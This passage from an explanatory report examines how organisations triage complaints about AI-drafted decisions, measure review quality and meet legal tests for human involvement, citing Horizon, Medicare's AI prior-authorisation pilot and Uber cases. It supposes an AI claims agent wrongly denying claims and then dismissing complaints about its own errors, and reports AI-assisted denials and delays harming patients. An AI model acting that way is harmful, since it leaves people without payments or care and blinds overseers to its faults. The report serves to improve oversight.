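A larger problem is that nobody knows the cause of a flag when it arrives. If the ten extra flags are spread evenly across the 25 categories, each category gets less than one extra flag every two days, and sorting doesn't make the fault easier to spot. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when a few faults produced many different complaints. Staff therefore need to be able to sort the same flags in several ways, such as by product, symptom or software version.

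A method that looks for a rise in flags will not find a fault that has existed since the system's first day, because that fault's flags are already part of the normal 100. The Dalmellington bug was one such fault. According to Fraser, it had been in the new version of Horizon since that version was introduced in 2010. To find faults like this, someone has to investigate the causes of some flags even when the numbers are steady.

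### What the queue has to record, and who has to act on it

A record that could expose the weather agent's error would include the type of claim, the reason for the denial, Laura's complaint in her own words, and the district the agent searched. It would also include the decision date and the versions of the AI model, its instructions and its data sources. The decision date matters more than the flag date because customers may take days or weeks to complain, so sorting by flag date would spread complaints about one day's faulty decisions over a month.

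When the handler corrects the decision, she should record why it was wrong. A note such as "searched the wrong district" lets a colleague find other cases with the same error, while "paid on appeal" is only enough to close Laura's. Keeping the customer's own words guards against flags being sorted badly. Post Office Limited cites evidence that an update from Fujitsu's helpdesk could fail to reach the engineers if staff chose the wrong category.

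An organisation can learn more from version records if it introduces changes gradually. If it gave the new version of the AI to half its customers, chosen at random, the old version would produce two flags a day in the illustrative category and the faulty new one seven. The gap would pass three standard deviations on the second day, a day later than before, but only half as many customers would be exposed each day. A news story that prompted complaints would also affect both groups alike.

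Horizon itself provides an example of flags working well. One Monday in February 2007, after a weekend software release, six postmasters reported that their accounts did not balance when they sent cash back to the Post Office. An automated report found 13 more cases. Fujitsu removed the release that night. The fault affected 49 branches that week, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's copy of Fujitsu's report. The complaints came together, described the same task and followed an obvious change, and someone had the power to reverse that change without waiting for a code fix. The removal failed on one counter, where the error turned up again in April, so flags are worth watching after a repair too.

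A person who can halt the system needs to be able to act before the cause is certain. In September 2025, Anthropic reversed a suspect change for its Sonnet 4 model even though it could not reproduce the bug in that model. An insurer could similarly return to an earlier version of its weather agent, or let the agent keep drafting approvals but not denials. At the Post Office, by contrast, junior employees did not feel able to report problems to more senior staff, and from 2008 to 2016 the last person staff could refer a disputed shortfall to was himself relatively junior and had little technical knowledge.

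Halting a system over every flag would be excessive. In May 2005, one postmaster reported that a button had appeared when it should have been inactive. Fujitsu could not reproduce the problem and feared that changing the code would cause new ones, so it recorded the report in case others followed. That seems a sensible response to a single small error, provided the people who handle the next complaint can search the record. The Post Office, however, had no access to Fujitsu's log of known errors.

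A system should not be the only reviewer of customers' complaints about it. If the weather agent triages Laura's flag, it may search the wrong district again and mark her complaint as unfounded. A different AI model could help group similar complaints, but it might rely on the same faulty data, so a person should check a sample of complaints, including ones the model dismissed, against independent evidence.

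People who rely on a software supplier's account can miss the same faults as the software. In 2010, a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal review that defended Horizon. He later accepted that the managing director had asked only for reasons to be reassured, and that the review contained claims he had not tested, some of them from an engineer at Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier. In 2019, the Post Office moved the investigation of disputed corrections to a separate team from the one that issues them. An insurer could likewise have someone outside the team that runs the weather agent decide whether a group of complaints points to a fault.

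## What does a 48-hour triage promise guarantee?

A promise to triage customer flags within 48 hours guarantees only a first look, not a correction. Even that first look can come much more than two days after the complaint, depending on how the firm counts the 48 hours.

### How long is 48 hours?

Suppose Laura complains about her denied claim at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The insurer could read the 48-hour promise in at least four ways.

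| How the insurer counts | Latest time for triage | Hours after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour counts | Sunday, 5 p.m. | 48 |
| Two business days | Tuesday, 5 p.m. | 96 |
| Every hour counts, but only from when staff log the flag at 9 a.m. on Monday | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | 112 |
| Only working hours count, at eight a day | The second Monday, 5 p.m. | 240 |

A firm can also wait until a flag is complete before it starts counting the 48 hours. The Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images published without the subject's consent, gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a "valid request", according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the subject did not consent, and contact details. Some of this is unavoidable, because a platform has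 to find the image to remove it. But someone who forgets the signature may wait two days without realizing that the 48 hours never began. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the act, advises platforms to number each request and let people follow its status, which would help them notice that a request was incomplete.

"Triage" is also ambiguous. If software labels Laura's complaint "claim dispute, low urgency" within a second, the insurer has arguably kept its promise before a person has read it. Automatic sorting can help by moving an urgent flag to the front of the queue overnight. But Laura will probably assume that a person has looked at her case, so the insurer should tell her if nobody has.

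The original decision usually stays in force meanwhile, so a banned user remains locked out however promptly someone sorts her flag.

### Medicare's three-day limit

A pilot in the US government's Medicare programme shows how far practice can differ from a written time limit. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for 13 types of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial. The companies make first decisions rather than handle flags, but they also have to answer queued requests on time.

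Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, was supposed to issue a first decision within three days. On 6 February, CMS told the company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes.

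CMS also learned that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had not sent any decision letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review. Even if that is true, a patient can't act on an approval she hasn't received, so a time limit should run until the answer reaches the customer, not just until someone makes the decision.

In Ohio, the contractor's online portal was due to open on 5 January and still wasn't working a month later. A clock that started only when a request came through the portal would not have recorded that delay.

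The letters don't show how individual patients fared. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot, includes complaints from hospitals in Washington state. The University of Washington's medical system said it waited 15 to 20 days for answers. According to the report, CMS's standards allow three days for routine requests and one for urgent ones. Urgent requests took as long as routine ones. Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

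A service level measures only the company's time, so patients could still lose time even if the company always answered within three days. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who learned during a clinic visit that his usual injection now needed approval. He had to return about a month later to get it, and spent ten hours on the road in all.

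### Average, median or maximum

A firm can meet a 48-hour target on average while keeping some customers waiting for much longer. Suppose it triages 90 of 100 flags after one day and the other ten after 11 days. The average wait is

(90 × 1 + 10 × 11) ÷ 100 = 2 days

The firm could truthfully report an average wait of 48 hours, a median wait of 24 hours, or 90% of flags triaged on time. Only a promise to triage every flag within 48 hours would have covered the ten customers who waited 11 days.

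The figures that American health insurers must publish don't show how often they miss the legal deadlines for decisions. In 2025, the median wait for a decision on a routine prior authorisation request was about one day, according to KFF, far below the legal limits of 14 or 15 days. But insurers have to report only the median and average waits. Reporting the share of requests approved within set times is optional.

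An average well above the median is a sign that some people waited a long time. Hawaii Med-QUEST (2026), the state's Medicaid agency, reports 122,333 routine requests in 2025, with a median wait of one day and an average of 4.2 days. Half of the requests took a day or less. For the average to reach 4.2, the slower half must have averaged at least

2 × 4.2 − 1 = 7.4 days

The average also limits how many requests could have taken more than 14 days, the maximum for Medicaid managed care that year. If a share *s* of requests did, they alone would contribute more than 14*s* days to the average, so *s* must be below 4.2 ÷ 14, or 30%. The published figures are consistent with anywhere from zero to almost 37,000 late decisions.

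Wisconsin DHS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Year 2025* shows a similar gap, with a median of 1.0 day for routine requests and an average of 3.1. The slower half therefore averaged at least 5.2 days, against a limit of seven. A firm that wants customers to trust its service level should publish the share of flags that missed it and the longest wait. Its software can produce both as easily as an average.

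### What faster triage is worth

At the illustrative firm, the AI gets 100 of its 10,000 daily drafts wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 20 of these, the other 80 go out, and customers flag 5% of those 80. The triage promise then covers four of the 100 errors.

If *c* is the reviewers' catch rate, *f* is the share of the remaining errors that customers flag, and the firm corrects every error that customers flag, the share of all errors it corrects is

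*c* + (1 − *c*)*f* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%

Doubling the flag rate to 10% would raise the share of errors caught or flagged to 28%. Raising the catch rate from 20% to 25% would raise it to almost 29%, and the additional errors caught would never reach a customer. Faster triage wouldn't change this share. For every 100 errors, it would give four people an earlier answer but do nothing for the 76 whose errors nobody caught or flagged.

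Speed matters more when many errors have the same cause. Suppose one systematic fault produces all 80 wrong decisions the firm sends out each day. Customers take five days to flag them, triage takes two days and repair takes three. The firm sends out 10 × 80 = 800 wrong decisions before it fixes the fault. The table compares some ways to reduce that number.

| Change | Days the fault continues | Wrong decisions sent | Saved |
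|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 800 | – |
| Triage takes one day instead of two | 9 | 720 | 80 |
| Customers flag after three days instead of five | 8 | 640 | 160 |
| Reviewers catch 40% instead of 20% | 10 | 600 | 200 |
| Staff halt the faulty drafts at triage, before the repair | 7 | 560 | 240 |
| Staff triage reviewers' rejections as well as customer flags | 5 | 400 | 400 |

The largest saving would come from triaging reviewers' rejections as well as customer complaints. Reviewers already reject 20 drafts with this fault on the first day, five days before any customer complains, so the repair could start much earlier. This would take extra work because reviewers also reject correct drafts. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, staff would have to sort through 198 correct drafts a day to find the 20 with the fault.

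The table leaves out doubling the flag rate because this would prevent no wrong decisions if staff can recognise the fault from the first few flags. In practice they may need more. If they need 20 flags and four arrive a day, the fault continues for 15 days and produces 1,200 wrong decisions. If eight arrive a day, it continues for 12.5 days and produces 1,000. Doubling the flag rate then prevents 200 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as halving the triage time would.

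In this example, cutting a day from triage always prevents 80 wrong decisions, which is a tenth of the original 800. If the firm triaged rejections and also halted faulty drafts at triage, the fault would last only two days and produce 160 wrong decisions, so cutting a day would halve the damage. It therefore makes sense to shorten the other delays before paying for faster triage.

### When the queue grows

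A manager can check a claim about waiting times by counting the open flags. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, gives

open flags = flags arriving per day × average days each flag waits

If every flag waits two days and 100 arrive each day, the queue holds the past two days' flags, or 200. The same calculation works when waits vary and staff handle flags out of order, as long as the queue isn't steadily growing or shrinking. A manager who finds 600 open flags with 100 arriving a day therefore knows that the average wait is about six days, even if the monthly report lists it as two.

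At the University of Washington, for example, almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections because of the approval delays. If each approval took 15 to 20 days, about five to seven requests were arriving each day. At that rate, a three-day wait would leave only 15 to 20 patients in the queue. This is a rough estimate, because some patients may also have waited for an appointment after approval.

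A firm can keep its promise for months and then break it within days when flags surge. Suppose staff can triage 100 flags a day, the queue is empty and 150 a day start to arrive. The backlog grows by 50 a day. After *n* days it holds 50*n* flags, and a new flag at the back has to wait

50*n* ÷ 100 = *n* ÷ 2 days

After four days, the wait reaches 48 hours, and every later flag misses the deadline.

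A surge like this may well mean that the AI has developed a fault, so the promise fails when customers most need it. If customers flag 5% of wrong decisions, 50 extra flags a day come from 1,000 extra wrong decisions a day. If customers also take five days to complain, the firm first misses its deadline nine days after the fault began, when it has already sent out 9,000 extra wrong decisions.

Recovery can take longer than the surge. After ten days at 150 flags a day, the backlog is 500. If arrivals then return to 100 a day, staff can only keep pace, and the wait stays at five days. If arrivals fall to 80, staff clear 20 old flags a day and need 15 days to bring the wait back down to 48 hours. A company that guarantees 48-hour triage therefore needs spare capacity, or people it can move to the queue at short notice.

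Sorting flags well also helps. If 15 of the 150 daily flags are urgent and staff take those first, urgent customers get a same-day answer throughout the surge. Four days into the surge, the other customers wait about 2.4 days instead of two.

### Meeting a deadline on paper

Overstretched staff can meet a triage deadline without helping the customer. They can send an automatic acknowledgement and record it as triage, ask for a document they don't need to stop the clock, or close the flag and invite the customer to complain again.

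Suppose staff receive 100 flags and close 40 of them with a standard letter that doesn't address the complaint. Half of those 40 customers complain again and get a proper answer. The firm now records 120 flags closed, all within 48 hours. The team looks more productive, although 20 people gave up without a proper answer and another 20 had to complain twice.

Hospital waiting targets show both the benefit and the danger of a deadline. In 2004, England set a target for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Departures bunched in the last few minutes before the limit. Some of those patients probably got treatment sooner than they otherwise would have. Others may have been moved to a ward or an observation unit mainly because the move ended their recorded wait. The bunching shows that staff responded to the deadline, but we can't tell from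 it how many patients were better off.

In the Medicare pilot, CMS told Virtix that healthcare providers had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters. There is no evidence that Virtix sent them to meet a deadline, and a rushed start could explain them. But a company that checked only whether letters went out on time would count a blank one as a success.

A percentage target also gives staff under pressure a reason to neglect late flags. If a firm promises to triage 90% of flags within 48 hours, a flag that has waited 49 hours can no longer help it meet the target. Staff may take a new flag instead and leave the late one for weeks. Complicated flags are the most likely to be left waiting this way.

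Deadlines can also push staff towards the decision that is safest for the firm. Platforms that break the Take It Down Act risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The act also protects platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith. A moderator who is unsure about an image as the 48 hours run out therefore has good reason to remove it, even if the request might be malicious. In a claims department, a deadline probably pushes staff to uphold a denial instead, because that takes less work than reopening the file.

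A firm can limit premature closing of flags by measuring the time from a customer's first complaint to a full answer, without restarting the clock if the customer has to come back. Closing a flag early would then no longer help meet the target. The firm's figures would look worse at first, which may be why a manager would hesitate to make the change.

### Deadlines that fit the harm

A two-day wait matters little for some decisions and is far too long for others. If a shop wrongly refuses a $40 refund, it can pay the money a week later and add something for the trouble. A later payment can't undo an eviction or a week without treatment in the same way.

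Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington state, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. According to Senator Maria Cantwell's office, the Medicare pilot denied the claim on 4 March 2026 and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. He therefore waited at least 23 days for the denial and another 26 for its reversal. While he waited, he couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. A firm's statistics would count his appeal as a wrong decision successfully corrected, even though the approval couldn't make up for the weeks he had lost.

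American rules on prior authorisation partly reflect this difference. Insurers have 72 hours to answer an urgent request and much longer for a routine one. Federal rules generally treat a request as urgent if the standard wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover function. A request might not qualify if waiting would leave the patient in pain but in no lasting danger.

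A flag queue could use a broader test, based on what the customer will lose before someone answers and whether the firm can restore it. A seller whose account is banned loses income every day, and a banned student may lose access to notes before an exam. Anthropic reduces part of this harm by letting banned users of its consumer plans log in to request a copy of their data, although it may restrict the export depending on why it banned them.

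For the most serious decisions, a firm can suspend the decision while it examines the flag. Suppose a flag has probability *p* of being justified. Leaving a wrong decision in force does harm *H*, and suspending a correct one costs *C*. On average, suspension does less damage if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If only four flags in 100 are justified, *H* must be more than 24 times *C*. A wrongful eviction might well be that much worse than letting a tenant stay another week, but a delayed refund would not meet that threshold. Restoring a banned account for two days may do little damage if its owner posted something rude, but a lot if the owner was defrauding buyers. Partial measures, such as letting a seller complete existing orders but not take new ones, can lower *C*.

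A firm could also decide in advance what happens if it misses its deadline. The EU's AI Act has such a rule for companies that want to test high-risk AI systems in the real world. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat its test plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which limits the damage if the approval was a mistake. A firm could similarly restore a low-risk account automatically if nobody has triaged its owner's flag after 48 hours, so that the customer doesn't have to wait longer because the firm is late.

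### Legal time limits

Legal deadlines differ mainly in what has to happen before they expire. The limits below are for removing something, deciding a request or notifying an authority, and none is for triage.

| Rule | What must happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | The platform removes the image and known identical copies | 48 hours after a valid request |
| US prior authorisation, urgent | The insurer decides | 72 hours |
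| US prior authorisation, routine: Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care | The insurer decides | 7 calendar days since January 2026 |
| US prior authorisation, routine: HealthCare.gov | The insurer decides | 15 days |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform handles a complaint about a ban or removal | "Timely", with no number of days |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | The provider of a high-risk system reports to the authority | Generally 15 days after learning of the incident |

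Of these, the Take It Down Act gives the affected person the strongest guarantee, because the platform has to remove the image within 48 hours. The platform also has to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, so the victim doesn't need to report each one. A comparable rule for AI-drafted decisions would require a firm to correct the flagged decision and look for others with the same error. This would be much harder than removing an image, because software can match copies of a file quickly, but someone has to investigate a denied claim to find out whether the denial was wrong.

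The limit for routine requests fell from 14 days to seven at the start of 2026. Insurers can still extend it to 14 calendar days in total, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. An extension may be reasonable if the insurer is waiting for a scan, but the patient can then wait as long as the old limit allowed.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, gives platforms more freedom. It requires them to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no fixed deadline, so a user who has waited three weeks can't point to a day on which the platform broke the law. She can take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide.

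The AI Act's deadline serves a different purpose because the report goes to an authority, not the customer. As adopted in 2024, the act shortens the 15-day deadline to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes early warning as one of the aims. Early warning could help reveal a systematic fault, but a wrongly refused refund would hardly count as a serious incident.

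The reporting duty may also have little practical effect for now. The EU planned to apply it from August 2026, but a law published that July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's own list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. The first group includes systems used in employment and for access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

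Some organisations set no deadline for replying. Anthropic sets none for ban appeals and attributes its slow replies to a recent launch and more email. This is at least candid about the surge, and a company that can't predict its workload may be right not to promise a response time it would often miss. But a user who hears nothing for a week can't tell whether her appeal is still in the queue or has been lost.

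The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that someone who reports an intimate image can report the platform to the regulator if it hasn't removed the image or responded after 48 hours. A firm with a voluntary service level could offer something similar by naming a person customers can contact once the deadline has passed, and giving that person the authority to change the decision.

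## When does the law count a human check as real?

Authority to change a decision is also central to the legal tests for whether a person took a real part in making it. Under European data protection law, a company whose reviewers only sign off on what the software produces can lose a lawsuit or pay a fine. The tests mostly concern what the reviewer knew, what she could see and what she was free to change. None of them sets a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch, so reviewers who miss most errors may still pass.

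### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them similarly strongly. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Allianz, which fully automates about half of its German pet insurance claims, might rely on the contract exception. A small refund probably doesn't affect anyone enough to fall under the article.

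*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the EU's guidelines require human intervention to be more than a symbolic step. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee click once. Under the guidelines, the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a draft from an outside AI supplier if a firm's reviewers nearly always follow it.

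### Uber's risk team

Uber drivers have tested the rule in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters. One case involved four drivers who lost their accounts over alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. It said its internal protocols required them to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

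On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had deactivated three of the four drivers by automated means alone. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber had not shown that the Krakow team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the ban permanent.

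The remaining driver had a personal interview with Uber before losing the account, and the court accepted this as a plausible sign of real human involvement. An interview is worth looking for because it can bring out facts the software never had. A driver accused of a needless detour might explain that the police had closed the road. But an interview doesn't show that the interviewer was willing to change her mind. The court's finding on human involvement also did not depend on whether the fraud accusation was true.

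Because the interview counted as a real human check, it also weakened that driver's claim to know how the software judged the case. The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The final version of the EU's AI Act later added a right to an explanation for some decisions based on high-risk systems.

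The three successful drivers won access to their data and information about the decision, but did not win back their accounts. In an earlier case, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reinstate drivers within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) reports that by October 2023, Uber owed €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the information the appeal court had ordered. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the total covers 146 days of delay.

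### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

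Uber disputes this and has appealed, so the decision is not final. The company told Reuters that its policies include human review and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026)). It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That figure excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

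Those suspensions matter most to an organisation that lets an AI act first and has someone review the case later. Uber says they were usually brief, and that a person reviewed each case before a permanent ban for fraud. The authority still treated the suspension as a decision in its own right, because a suspended driver can't earn money through Uber. If the courts agree, a company that freezes accounts automatically will need one of Article 22's exceptions, however good its later review is.

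In another claim against Uber, a foundation called WIE International argues that the company breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses who gets the ride, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. People could hardly review these decisions one by one, because passengers would not wait while a person checked every offer. If the foundation wins, Uber may have to change how the system works instead of adding reviewers.

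### Britain's reliance on objections

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The articles' safeguards have applied since 5 February 2026.

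Companies in the UK now have much more freedom to make significant decisions entirely by automated means, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law has in effect moved some of the burden of catching errors from reviewers to customer flags, which is risky when customers can't recognise an error or don't think it's worth reporting.

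These safeguards apply only when human involvement is not meaningful. A customer whose case goes to a careless but formally adequate reviewer could therefore be worse off than one whose case goes to no reviewer, because the reviewer misses the error and the customer loses her right under these articles to contest it. She may have another route, such as an insurance complaint, but her protection depends largely on how strictly the regulator reads "meaningful". The ICO's guidance on human review helps here because it treats a reviewer's caseload as relevant, as well as the reviewer's job title.

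### What the AI Act requires of the system

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, not just individual decisions. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

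Article 14 also requires the system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Awareness is a weak remedy, judging by the flight-simulation study in which telling students to verify each instruction had no significant effect. A manufacturer could add a warning to the screen and a paragraph to the manual without making reviewers better at catching errors.

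The act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Companies don't yet have to meet these duties, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. Many AI-drafted decisions will fall outside them even then. The act's list of high-risk uses includes dismissals, public benefits, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, but not shop refunds or claims for spoiled food.

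### California's corroboration rule

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one will have to direct a human to corroborate the decision (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had said it would be the first such law in the United States if enacted (McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

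This rule is stricter than the European ones in one respect, because the reviewer's conclusion binds the employer. If she finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it, the employer must not use it for the decision. A European reviewer needs the authority to change a decision, but Article 22 doesn't specify when she must use it.

The weakness is that the reviewer can corroborate the output with the data that produced it, not only with personnel files, witness interviews or examples of the employee's work. Suppose a warehouse system credits one worker's scans to a colleague and recommends dismissing the first worker for low output. A reviewer who opens the scan log will find the same low figure and can truthfully report that the data support the recommendation. Michigan's investigators had a similar problem when they followed the same wage-averaging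 practice as the computer. The word "corroborate" also directs the reviewer towards reasons to agree, although the experiment with auditors suggests that people who know a case well do better when they look for reasons to disagree.

The June version of the bill required a human reviewer to carry out an independent investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Lawmakers later dropped this requirement and weakened other protections. An earlier version would have let workers request a copy of the last 12 months of their own data, but the current one gives them a description of it, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Lawmakers also removed "deactivation" from the decisions the main rule covers, so the rule may not protect drivers in the same position as Uber's.

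The law sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager half an hour and costs $30 (an illustrative figure), an employer that skips reviews saves money unless the state penalises more than 6% of its violations. The risk of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, since a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. Once the state shows in such a case that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system. An employer with no record of what its reviewer looked at would struggle to prove this.

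### How a supervised decision can still be automatic

The EDPS paper on human oversight examines why a human check can formally satisfy a rule and still achieve little, though it doesn't interpret the law. It rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system. If that person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the decision equivalent to an automated one. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to plan their oversight accordingly.

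The paper also argues that reviewers cannot always use the authority they have been given. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the power to override it, which would have looked like a real human check to a regulator who read only their job descriptions. But the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

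Even a reviewer with real authority may not want to use it. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. The EDPS therefore includes "fitting intentions" among its conditions for effective oversight. None of the four laws has an equivalent condition, and it would be hard to write one, but a regulator can ask whether a company rewards its reviewers for speed or low payouts.

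### Could she intervene, and does she?

The four standards below overlap on the reviewer's authority and information, but only the EDPS paper explicitly lists enough time as a criterion. The British articles name none of these criteria and leave the definition of "meaningful" to regulations and guidance.

| Standard | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Can change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Not named |
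| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can override or stop the system | Required, with training | Enough to interpret the output | Not named |
| California's SB 947 | Employer can't use output she rejects | Not named | The system's data or other evidence | Not named |
| EDPS paper | Can override without fear of consequences | Required, with training | Enough to evaluate the decision | Enough for the type of case |

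A reviewer with full authority, good training and the entire file can't do much with them in 30 seconds. The rules don't set a minimum review time, but a court could still decide that such a short review is not meaningful.

A reviewer can also meet every criterion and still miss most errors. Suppose two European lenders have AI systems that each wrongly refuse 100 loans. The first has trained reviewers with authority, the full file and five minutes per case, and they catch 20 of the errors. The second has no reviewers, but a separate automated check catches 80. The first lender's decisions probably fall outside Article 22. The second lender needs one of the article's exceptions, even though it sends out a quarter as many wrongful refusals. The gap between people and the automated classifier in Anthropic's coding experiment was about as large.

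Lawmakers have good reasons not to require a minimum catch rate. A company could meet it by testing its reviewers on easy errors. A court deciding one person's case also needs to know what happened in that case, which an average can't show. But evidence about results could still support a company's claim that its reviewers affect decisions. Uber might have had a stronger defence if it had shown how often its risk team cleared drivers flagged by the software.

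None of these laws requires reviewer rotation. The closest rule is the AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches, which adds a reviewer without replacing anyone. The EDPS recommends rotation, but its advice isn't binding. The evidence for rotation is still too uncertain to justify a legal duty.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Rules on human involvement can be worthwhile even if reviewers catch few errors, because they also settle who has to answer for a decision. Uber told the four drivers that their deactivation was final, and three of them got no details of what they had supposedly done. In court, Uber had to explain the decision, and it lost because it couldn't show what its staff had contributed. Without such a rule, a company could more easily blame the software or the supplier that built it.

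A person who loses her job or income may also value a hearing for its own sake. She can explain circumstances that a form doesn't cover, and if the decision goes against her, she knows that someone listened. A better automated check can't offer this, so the second lender's customers may have reason to complain even though that lender makes fewer mistakes.

One objection is that the reviewer becomes a convenient person to blame, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The laws partly avoid this by penalising the company, as when the Dutch authority fined Uber rather than the staff in Krakow. The EDPS argues that managers should investigate why the system and procedures let an error through instead of blaming the reviewer.

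A human contact also helps only if that person can act on a complaint. Under SB 947, a dismissed employee must receive contact details for a human who can tell her more about the decision and her right to a description of her data. The law doesn't require that person to be able to reopen the case, and it doesn't give the employee a right to an internal appeal.

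## How can an organisation measure whether its checks work?

An organisation can pass all these legal tests without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. The easiest figures to collect, such as overrides, flags and deadlines met, can look good while a check is failing. To learn more, the organisation can do what the researchers did and plant known errors among the drafts its staff review, then recheck a random sample of real drafts. Both methods take staff time and tend to make reviewers look better than they are.

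### Overrides, flags, deadlines and confidence

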